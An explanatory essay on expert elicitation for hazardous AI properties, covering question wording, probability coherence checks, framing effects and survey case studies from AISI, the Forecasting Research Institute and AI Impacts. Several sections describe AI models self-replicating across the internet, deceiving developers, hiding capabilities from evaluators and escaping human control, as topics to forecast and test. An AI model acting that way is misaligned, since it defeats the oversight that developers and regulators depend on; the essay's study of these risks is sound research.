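# Expert elicitation on hazardous AI capabilities and the effect of how the question is framed

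## What expert elicitation is and which AI hazards it is applied to

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting judgements, usually probabilities, from specialists. Analysts use it when a decision cannot wait for data. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes a panel that had to judge whether ultrafine particles in the air cause disease, before there was enough research to settle the question. Researchers now ask specialists similar questions about how likely AI systems are to show some hazardous property, and by when. A *hazardous property* is a capability (what the system can do) or propensity (what it tends to do) that could lead to serious harm.

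In AI safety, expert elicitation, which gathers answers from people, is easily confused with *capability elicitation*, which means drawing the best performance out of an AI model, for example by writing better prompts or giving it access to tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that such techniques can improve a model's results as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Capability elicitation matters to expert elicitation because an expert who reads a test score needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

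### Why judgement is needed

Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past accidents, but there are no past cases to count for a property that no AI system has yet shown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available evidence on AI risk into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and finds the first two insufficient. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) indicate whether a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Incident records often leave out which AI tools the attackers had, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's role.

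Tests measure existing models, while a question about 2035 mostly concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Even for today's models, a low score is not conclusive, because current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A high score is not enough to estimate risk, because the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and by which route. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

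Experts can reason across these gaps, but only from the same limited evidence. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on. Knol and colleagues regard the results of elicitation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that can support policy until better research is available.

Some analysts doubt that experts should always be asked for a probability. Lohn (2026), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that subjective assessment may be the best evidence available on catastrophic AI risk, but recommends using other tools alongside it. He imagines a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A forecaster who answers "one in three" gives a sensible number but hides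 how little evidence supports it. Elicitation can meet part of this objection by asking for ranges as well as best guesses, but it can't supply the missing information.

### Where the method came from

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method, one of the first formal procedures for eliciting expert judgement, at the American research organisation RAND early in the Cold War. It puts the same questions to a panel in repeated anonymous rounds, with feedback between rounds. Its first subjects included the probability and intensity of enemy attacks. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into one estimate. The nuclear industry also uses expert judgement to estimate quantities it cannot measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative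 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites this precedent for having experts translate model capabilities into levels of risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency have also used elicitation.

An expert elicitation is "structured" when the organisers fix the procedure beforehand and write it down, so that others can inspect or repeat it. In the version that Knol and colleagues set out, the organisers first work out what kind of uncertainty they face. They then settle the scope and format, choose the experts, design the protocol and prepare the session. After that, they collect the experts' judgements and, where it makes sense, combine them.

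Much of the skill goes into choosing what to ask. One Dutch study concerned *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that spreads between chicken carcasses during processing. The experts did not know enough to estimate the coefficients of the transmission model directly, so the organisers asked about quantities the experts knew from their work and calculated the coefficients from the answers.

### Capability, propensity and harm

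A question about an "AI hazard" has to specify which capabilities it covers, as autonomous replication shows. AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark for this hazard, defines it as an AI system's ability to make copies of itself that can then spread over the internet. The earlier *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, grouped it with acquiring resources and adapting to new challenges, and suggested that forecasts of the whole group could inform decisions on security and monitoring.

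AI models have quickly become better at replicating themselves in tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that success rates in its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes separate tests by the security laboratory Palisade Research, in which the rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think that small models may be only months from replicating on everyday internet-connected devices.

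These results come from simplified settings. Palisade's target computers had weak defences, and its agents knew which machines to attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI judged the models it had tested unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get into new computing resources and keep access to them.

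In that same assessment, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and it cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try. A test in which researchers instruct an agent to copy itself gives almost no evidence of what the agent would do uninstructed.

Copies of an AI system could spread without causing serious harm. They might do little more than use up other people's computing time, or defenders might remove them within days. A catastrophe would require the copies to survive and then pursue serious damage, either on their own or at someone's direction. An expert could reasonably assign a 95% probability to the capability existing by some year, a much lower probability to the propensity, and a still lower one to catastrophe.

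*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on two groups of forecasters with opposed views on AI risk. They disagreed about how soon AI systems would far exceed human capabilities, how commonly such systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. A single overall probability from each group would not have shown which of these questions they disagreed about.

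### The hazards that panels have judged

The most detailed numerical work is on misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated *uplift*, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, in this case to attack a computer system. They had to infer it from the benchmark tasks that a model could solve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated biological risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

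Loss of human control is harder to break into steps. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants read five scenarios, rated how realistic each one was, ranked them by risk and estimated quantities such as how often the hazard would arise. Participants had mixed opinions on which scenario carried the most risk.

The broadest exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. One of the risks is "dangerous capabilities", which includes deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% probability of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 without new safeguards, and about 12% with pragmatic safeguards. These are probabilities of harm, so nobody can work out from them how likely it is that a model will be able to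 copy itself by 2030. Saeri and colleagues add that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

### A judgement about timing as a curve

Asking "when will it happen?" invites a single year, which leaves out both the expert's uncertainty and the possibility that the event never happens. A fuller answer is a cumulative curve. Let *T* be the year in which the event first occurs. Then

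F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The curve can rise or stay flat as *t* increases, but it cannot fall, because whatever has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Nor does it have to reach 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, gives three points on such a curve in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The event is a global catastrophe, related to AI, in which over a tenth of all living people die within five years. On the assumption that AI progresses slowly, the median expert's answers were:

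| Year *t* | F(t) | Probability added since the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | – |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.92 percentage points in 20 years |
| 2100 | 2% | 1 percentage point in 50 years |

The cumulative probability rises by about 0.046 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.02 points a year afterwards, so these experts placed the higher annual risk before 2050. The remaining 98% covers every later date and "never", so the curve gives no median date within the century.

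Each point on the curve is a median over experts, so the curve may not match any one person's view. The curve also holds only under its condition. With rapid progress, the figure for 2030 rises to 1%, more than twelve times the curve's value.

Experts can estimate the probability that a hazardous capability will exist by a given date, as well as the probability that a harm will have occurred by then. If a certain harm can happen only through autonomous replication, its probability can't be higher than that of autonomous replication for any date. An expert who gives 5% for the capability by 2030 and 10% for the harm that requires it has made a mistake regardless of what happens, because the two estimates are inconsistent.

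### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

That mistake is a failure of *coherence*, which means that judgements are consistent with each other and with the rules of probability. Anyone can check coherence as soon as the answers come in. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Checking calibration takes many questions and usually years.

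*Accuracy* is how close forecasts are to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that five of ten events occur. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% for five of the events, four of which occur, and 20% for the other five, one of which occurs. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.16, because those forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

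An expert's probabilities can be coherent and still be badly wrong. For example, an expert might give each of ten hazardous capabilities a 10% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance of not appearing. These probabilities are coherent because each pair adds up to 100%, but they would be far too low for the capabilities appearing if six of the ten did.

Conversely, an expert's probabilities can be right on average but incoherent. Suppose another expert gives each of ten capabilities a 25% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 and, some pages later in the questionnaire, a 15% chance by the end of 2030. Each pair of answers is incoherent, because any capability that appears by the end of 2028 has also appeared by the end of 2030. If two of the ten appear before the end of 2028 and no more by the end of 2030, the correct answer to four of the twenty questions is "yes". That is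 20%, the same as the expert's average stated probability.

Real answers are often odd without being strictly contradictory. One expert in the cybersecurity study gave a value three times lower than the baseline from which the estimate was meant to start, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task, as though solving a harder task said nothing more about a model. (The same study uses "coherence to consensus" for something else, namely whether experts who stray further from the group's answer also report wider uncertainty.)

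Incoherent answers can result from carelessness or from the questionnaire itself. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of questions that are logically equivalent or whose answers logically constrain each other. Suppose the organisers split a large panel at random. One half gives a 20% probability that some AI system will replicate autonomously by 2030. The other half gives a 65% probability that none will, which implies a 35% probability that at least one will. The panel's estimate therefore depends on the wording, even though no individual expert has contradicted themselves.

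Writing a question about hazardous AI often involves choosing whether to ask about an event itself or about what would lead to it. An *outcome question* asks about a harm or event regardless of its cause, such as the probability that an AI-related catastrophe occurs by 2050. A *cause question* asks about a capability, propensity or condition that would lead to the outcome, or about the outcome when it results from one named cause, such as the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 that results from autonomous replication.

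## Writing a question that an expert can answer and events can settle

Whether organisers ask about an outcome or a cause, they need a question that every expert reads the same way and that later events can settle. To settle it, they need *resolution criteria*, written rules for deciding whether the forecast event has happened.

The organisers have to agree on what the terms in a question mean before they ask for numbers. If ten experts give dates for "human-level AI" and each has a different system in mind, the average of their answers doesn't estimate when any particular system will arrive. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) make this a rule for scientists who advise the European Food Safety Authority. Those scientists can use a subjective probability to express their uncertainty about a question once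 it is well defined.

The rule is harder to follow in AI safety because experts dispute some of the concepts. People who have never worried about a hazard may not know the term for it, so the answers come mostly from those who already worry. One remedy, borrowed from sociology and anthropology, is to ask experts to sort cards with terms from the field into groups and explain their choices as they go. The organisers can then find out where two experts use one word for different things before asking for any probabilities.

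People can interpret a question differently even when its terms are carefully defined. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study about a threefold acceleration of AI progress (METR, 2025). They defined the acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The participants' written reasons suggested that some of them had still understood the acceleration differently.

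### Rewriting a vague question

Two experts with the same view of the technology could give very different answers to the question "When will AI be able to deceive its developers?" One may think of a chatbot that gives an engineer a false answer, and reply that this happened years ago. The other may think of a system that hides a plan from a whole company for months, and say 2040.

The writer first has to name the property. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists that describes deception more narrowly. It describes a system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do certain dangerous things, such as copying itself without approval. This excludes trivial falsehoods and specifies whom the system misleads and about what. "Able to" refers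 to capability rather than propensity, so testers may instruct the system to deceive.

The question also needs a threshold, because "consistently" might mean six times in ten or 99 times in a hundred. Eight in ten is arbitrary, but specifying it means that experts don't each choose their own threshold. Some thresholds also need a cost limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. For a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the institute required a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more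 than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article sets a higher standard, describing AGI as beating "top human performance" on most such tasks. A reader who saw only the footnote would misunderstand what the panel had forecast.

The question must also specify who has to observe the property, and in what test. Otherwise two experts who agree about the technology could disagree about whether a developer's own announcement counts. For example, the question could require a government body to publish the result of a test of whether a model can hide a hazardous capability it has already shown. The government body tells the model to hide the capability, and the developer's evaluators, who do not know about the instruction, try to detect it. The test also needs a comparison in which the model is not hiding anything, because poor evaluators would miss the capability either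 way.

The writer then replaces "when" with a fixed date, or with several dates to get several points on the cumulative curve. Organisers can also ask whether the event will happen and then, supposing that it does, when. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. It would be wrong to call 2050 the experts' even-odds date. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly 40% by 2050, and the same sum for the experts' later date of 2065 gives roughly 60%, so even odds fall somewhere between. (The sum is approximate, because it combines medians taken over different answers.)

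Lastly, the writer states what to assume about safeguards and deployment. Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests could hide its capability, so testers should switch them off. Some experts might count only models on public sale, so the writer should specify whether unreleased ones qualify. Benford and colleagues point out that an estimate then holds only under its stated assumptions, and that the likelihood of other conditions remains unknown. Organisers sometimes vary an assumption to measure its effect. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute varied the pace of AI progress to partly separate the additional risk from rapid progress.

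With all these changes, the question might read:

> Assume that until the end of 2029 a government body regularly tests each leading developer's most capable model, released or not, with safeguards against misuse switched off. What is the probability that by 31 December 2029 the body will have published the following result? The body told a model to hide a hazardous capability that the model had already shown. Ten teams of the developer's evaluators, unaware of the instruction, each examined the model for five working days, and at least eight teams concluded that it lacked the capability. Ten other teams examined the same model when it had not been given the instruction, and at least eight found the capability.

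An expert can answer this question and a published report can settle it, but it is much narrower than the original, and a government may care more about unprompted deception. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists such trade-offs between rigour and relevance among ten challenges for forecasting in this area. METR faced the same problem in its pilot study. It wanted to know whether faster AI progress would transform society, but instead asked about unprecedented rises or falls in world energy consumption and about disasters on the scale of COVID. Energy statistics can settle a forecast, though a society could presumably change a great deal without an unprecedented change in its energy use.

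### When the property exists, when a test detects it and when it causes harm

The rewritten question is about a published test result. A developer might finish training a model with this capability in early 2028, the government body might publish its result in 2029, and the first serious harm might follow in 2032 or never.

Like a harm that depends on the capability, detection cannot come before the capability exists, provided that the test gives no false alarms. In the notation of the cumulative curve, for every year *t*,

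F_detected(t) ≤ F_exists(t).

Nothing fixes the order of detection and harm. The harm may be how people find out.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that such a model will exist by the end of 2029 and, if it does, a 70% chance that a published test will have shown it by then. The expert should answer 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Quoting that figure as the probability that the capability will exist understates the expert's view by 18 percentage points.

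This gap may be especially wide for deception, since a model that can mislead its evaluators might also hide that ability from them. Experts also have doubts about tests of hazardous capabilities in general. Schuett and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed, on a scale from −2 to 2, that the limits of existing model evaluations make it hard to set and check capability thresholds. The average was 1.21. Participants from the private sector agreed less, averaging 0.67, while the others averaged 1.46.

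### Three scenarios and no "none of these"

In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP gave its panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. The descriptions covered what AI would be able to do, whether or not people used it. A capability counted only if AI could perform it about as reliably as a human professional, at a computing cost no higher than that professional's salary for the same time. The survey had no "none of these" option.

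Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the survey's slow-progress scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". The critic thinks that calling so much progress "slow" may have raised respondents' expectations, and that the lowest scenario should have had progress stalling or creeping along. As evidence, the critic later pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting website with a reputation for optimism about AI, where forecasters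 did not expect household robots roughly like those in the scenario until mid-2032.

One of the report's authors replied that the panel had to choose the scenario "best matching" the state of AI, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still pick it. He said that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and made the answers worse, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. He also described LEAP as a portfolio in which other questions covered the full range of possibilities better.

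Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a grant to the institute, added to this defence. Several other questions in the survey allowed answers that implied very little progress. He argued that if the scenarios had distorted the panel's views, the panel's answers about them should conflict with its answers to those other questions, and he did not think they did. The critic responded that nobody can measure a wording effect from one version of a question, and that the institute would have had to give different versions to different people.

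The critic is right about the missing experiment, and the other questions are hard to line up with the scenarios. A later LEAP survey allows one fairly close comparison. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. That 80% is higher than the slow scenario's "half", so the supposedly high floor for software was lower than the typical expert expected. However, the experts answered some nine months later, and about a set of test tasks rather than freelance jobs. The floor for household robots may well have been too high. Putting both into one scenario made it hard to tell how demanding the scenario was.

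The phrase "best matching" lets a sceptic answer, but a vote for "slow" could mean the scenario as described or a complete standstill. The results therefore can't show how likely the panel thought a standstill was.

### A share of the panel reported as a probability

The institute also misreported the answers. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

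The question takes this indirect form because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was "rapid". A vote of the panel can settle the matter, and the organisers can then reward the people who predicted the vote well. But a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. As the critic notes, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

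Two forecasters with different beliefs can give the same answer:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that progress is rapid | 20% | 10% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 60% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | 10% | 20% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 24% | 24% |

For A, the expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. B also gets 24%, with half of A's probability of rapid progress, because B trusts the panel less. A could also reasonably answer 10%, which is the most likely share. If the organisers score answers by squared error, as the Brier score does, 24% is the better answer, but few people will work this out during a long survey. One of the panel's forecasters later said he had taken the question to be about the chance that each scenario would win the most votes.

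The institute corrected the report in two steps. It first agreed to add the words "best matching", which it had left out when it presented the results. By early December 2025 it had also changed the meaning of the 23% figure, so that the average expert now "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This was one question out of 18, and the correction makes the report accurate about what the institute asked, but it can't show how each respondent understood the question.

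The institute could have avoided the problem by asking respondents for both their own probability for each scenario and the expected vote. Its later AGI question is clearer because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, although this is the probability of a vote rather than of AGI.

### What experts find hard to rate

Better wording leaves some difficulties, even when the question is about AI systems that already exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found this when it asked computer scientists whether AI could pass tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe several rounds of this work, which began in 2016 with the OECD's test of adult literacy and numeracy. The experts answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each test question, imagining a team with one year and one million US dollars to build a system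 from current techniques.

When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, experts read the apparently precise wording in two ways. Some judged whether a system could answer those particular test questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broad ability, which is much harder to build. Some also thought a million dollars was unrealistic for a commercial AI project.

The OECD then gave the experts a document explaining what each test measured and how, with sample questions. It told them to imagine one system for the whole test instead of a separate one for each question. For a later study of tasks from various occupations, it removed the budget limit and allowed any amount of development work using established techniques. The experts also welcomed a new answer format, in which they rated their confidence that the system could do the task or chose "don't know".

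The experts understood the task better after these changes, but their ratings still varied widely. Between 2016 and the later rounds, agreement increased on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy ones. Yet when the experts discussed numeracy and explained their ratings, they largely agreed about what AI could do. Baret and colleagues blame the variation on remaining gaps in the instructions and on the experts' different specialisms, since a language specialist may not know the latest results in computer vision. Longer instructions might have helped, but the experts would read only so much before a long rating task.

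The OECD eventually turned towards benchmark results and formal evaluations, which the experts had already been citing to justify their ratings. These can be used only for systems that already exist. Members of the 2016 panel felt more confident forecasting the next five years than the next ten to twenty, because they could link the shorter forecast to research already under way.

Questions about acceptable risk are hard in a different way, because experts can agree on principles but be less sure about numbers. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about *thresholds*, the points above which an AI system needs extra precautions. A threshold might be a capability, an amount of computing power used in training, or a level of risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm. The experts readily agreed that outsiders should be able to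 verify whether a system has crossed a threshold, but almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative. The statement that there should be at least two levels of computing threshold received the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 13.7%.

The experts also tended to agree that risk thresholds are hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk (an average of 1.23 on the same scale). In a parallel public consultation, one participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". This is only indirect evidence about elicitation, because the survey asked for opinions about thresholds, not estimates of risk. A neutral answer can also mean that the respondent has no view on the policy.

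Experts in such a survey may strongly agree with a statement but interpret it differently. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" had one of the highest average scores, 1.47. Schuett and colleagues meant that regulators should update thresholds frequently, but they acknowledge that the word can also mean that a threshold is robust to changes in technology. An expert who wanted the threshold revised every year and one who wanted it never to need revising could both have ticked "strongly agree".

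## Asking about an outcome or about its causes

Even when experts interpret every term in a question the same way, their answers may depend on whether the organisers ask about a harm or about its causes. To measure this effect, organisers could randomly split a panel into three groups. One group would estimate the probability of some harm from AI, another would estimate the probability of a capability or propensity that could lead to it, and the third would estimate both. The organisers would then count how often the answers break the rules of probability.

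No published study of this kind appears to cover hazardous AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that asked different AI researchers slightly different questions, and from older psychology experiments on topics such as car repairs and Cold War politics.

Surveys often ask about causes and outcomes without asking how the two are connected. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which about 650 researchers judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Separate questions asked about human extinction. Comparing the two sets of answers would also require knowing how likely each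 researcher thought extinction would be if AI systems did seek power.

The choice of outcome can also affect which causes experts take seriously. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the categories of harm covered people and institutions but not AI systems. The experts' comments indicated that this omission had affected their ratings of AI welfare, so Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their figures and warned readers not to interpret its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

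### Tests of coherence

Let *H* be a harm and *C* a condition that might lead to it, both by the same date. In every possible future *C* either occurs or does not, so

P(H) = P(H|C) P(C) + P(H|not C) P(not C).

Here P(H|C) is the probability of the harm if the condition occurs. An expert's estimates of P(C), P(H|C) and P(H|not C) together imply a value for P(H), which the organisers can compare with the expert's direct answer.

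Some checks need fewer answers. P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|C) and P(H|not C), so it has to lie between them. The harm and the condition together also can't be more probable than the harm alone:

P(H and C) ≤ P(H).

This second check matters when a question asks about harm from one named cause, because the same harm could have other causes.

If *C* is necessary for *H*, then P(H|not C) is zero and the harm's cumulative curve can never rise above the condition's:

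F_H(t) ≤ F_C(t) for every year *t*.

Organisers need to check each year separately. Suppose an expert gives these answers:

| By the end of | Capability exists | Harm that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 2% |
| 2032 | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 70% | 50% |

Only the answers for 2032 are incoherent, so a questionnaire that asked only about 2028 and 2040 would not have revealed the problem. If the harm would take at least two years to follow from the capability, the limit is stricter, and F_H(t) cannot exceed F_C(t − 2).

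An expert who breaks this rule may not accept that the condition is necessary. For example, one expert might think an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would require a system that can replicate itself, while another thinks a system running on one rented server would be enough. The organisers should ask about this before they call the answers incoherent. They should also use the date the capability exists, not the date a test detects it.

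The inequalities also apply to a panel's medians. If every expert's probability for the harm is no higher than their probability for the condition, the median for the harm can't be higher than the median for the condition. The equation for P(H) is only approximate for medians, so organisers have to apply it to each expert's answers.

### A worked case

Suppose *C* is the existence, by the end of 2035, of an AI system that can copy itself across the internet and survive attempts to remove it. *H* is an AI-related incident that causes at least $100 billion of damage by the same date. An expert gives the following estimates:

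- P(C) = 0.40
- P(H|C) = 0.30
- P(H|not C) = 0.02

These imply

P(H) = (0.30 × 0.40) + (0.02 × 0.60) = 0.12 + 0.012 = 0.132.

The same expert says 0.05 when asked directly for the probability of the harm. The estimate calculated from the condition is more than 2.5 times as high.

At least one of the four answers has to change. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if the expert would accept 0.35 for P(C), 0.25 for P(H|C) and 0.01 for P(H|not C), the implied probability would still be 0.094. Changing only P(H|not C) can't close the gap either, because the futures with the capability already contribute 0.12, which is more than 0.05.

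The gap does not show which answer is wrong, so it is no reason to prefer 0.132 to 0.05 as a forecast. The expert may have forgotten about replication when asked about damage in general, in which case 0.05 is too low. Or the words "survive attempts to remove it" may have brought a frightening story to mind and made the 0.30 too high. The expert may also have assumed different safeguards in the two questions.

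When the organisers go back to the expert, replacing the probabilities with counts helps. They can ask the expert to imagine 1,000 possible futures. According to the expert's own answers, the capability exists in 400 of them, and serious damage follows in 120 of those. Serious damage also occurs in 12 of the 600 futures without the capability. That makes 132 futures with serious damage, while the expert's direct answer implies 50.

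The organisers first check that the expert had the same definitions, dates and safeguards in mind throughout. They can then show what each repair would require:

| If the expert changes only | The new value must be |
|---|---|
| P(H), the direct answer | 0.132 |
| P(C) | about 0.11 |
| P(H\|C) | 0.095 |
| P(H\|not C) | impossible, since it would have to be negative |

The expert may choose one of these or adjust several answers at once. Someone who realises that defenders would probably contain the copies before they did much damage has a reason to lower P(H|C), while someone who had not thought of replication has a reason to raise P(H). The organisers should not suggest which figure is right, and they should keep the original answers and the expert's reasons for changing them. If they rescale the answers to make them consistent without asking the expert, they lose the information about what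 the expert had overlooked.

### A question that named loss of control

The AI Impacts surveys contain a real case in which a narrower question received higher answers than a broader one. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but varied the cause. One version asked about any future advances in AI. Another asked about this outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 a third version repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues give these results:

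| Cause in the question | 2022: median, mean (respondents) | 2023: median, mean (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

Any catastrophe caused by loss of control over advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the median in the second row should be no higher than in the first. It was twice as high in both years. The time limit in the third row also narrows the question, and there the answers were consistent with this, with an equal median and a lower mean.

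No respondent saw more than one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The survey assigned the versions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the groups should have held similar views apart from chance differences. If all of them had answered coherently, the loss-of-control group would not have given higher answers overall. The 2023 difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was 3.2 percentage points and the published spreads imply a standard error of about 1.2. The 2022 difference was larger but came from only about 300 people, and taken alone it could be due to chance.

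The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers change. In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more when asked the broader question, and 51% did when asked about loss of control. That difference of about four percentage points moved the median from 5% to 10%.

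Several explanations are possible. Naming loss of control may have reminded people of a route to catastrophe they would otherwise have neglected. Some respondents may have read the question as conditional and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be *if* humans could not control AI, which is P(H|C) rather than P(H and C). AI Impacts also suggests that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "permanent and severe disempowerment" does. Humans who can't control AI are already partly disempowered, so the narrower wording may have drawn attention to disempowerment.

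AI Impacts defends its headline result by arguing that people who give at least 5% to a specific version of the problem must give at least 5% to the problem as a whole. The lower bound of 5% is safe because every version had a median at least that high. But the same argument applied to loss of control would imply a median of at least 10% for the broader question, and the people who answered that question gave a median of 5%.

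The survey's fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median for the broader question rose to 10% and its mean to 18.3%. The mean over all three versions was 18.2%, so the two narrower versions together must have averaged about the same as the broad one. The broader median has reached the earlier loss-of-control median, so the old gap between them would disappear unless the answers about loss of control rose too.

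The discrepancy was larger for another of the survey's questions, in which respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean across the three extinction questions, weighted by the number of respondents, was about 16.6%. Nearly everyone answered both types of question, so these means come from largely the same people. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

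Commenters on the blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* argued about whether the survey's extinction answers contradict each other. One suggested that they might not if some respondents think severe disempowerment would be good for humanity. Another pointed to the 100-year limit in one version of the question, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies beyond that. Neither suggestion seems enough to explain why one mean is almost twice as high as the other, especially as the version with the time limit also had a mean well above 9%. The two medians, however, were mostly the same, at 5%, so the discrepancy comes mainly from respondents with higher estimates.

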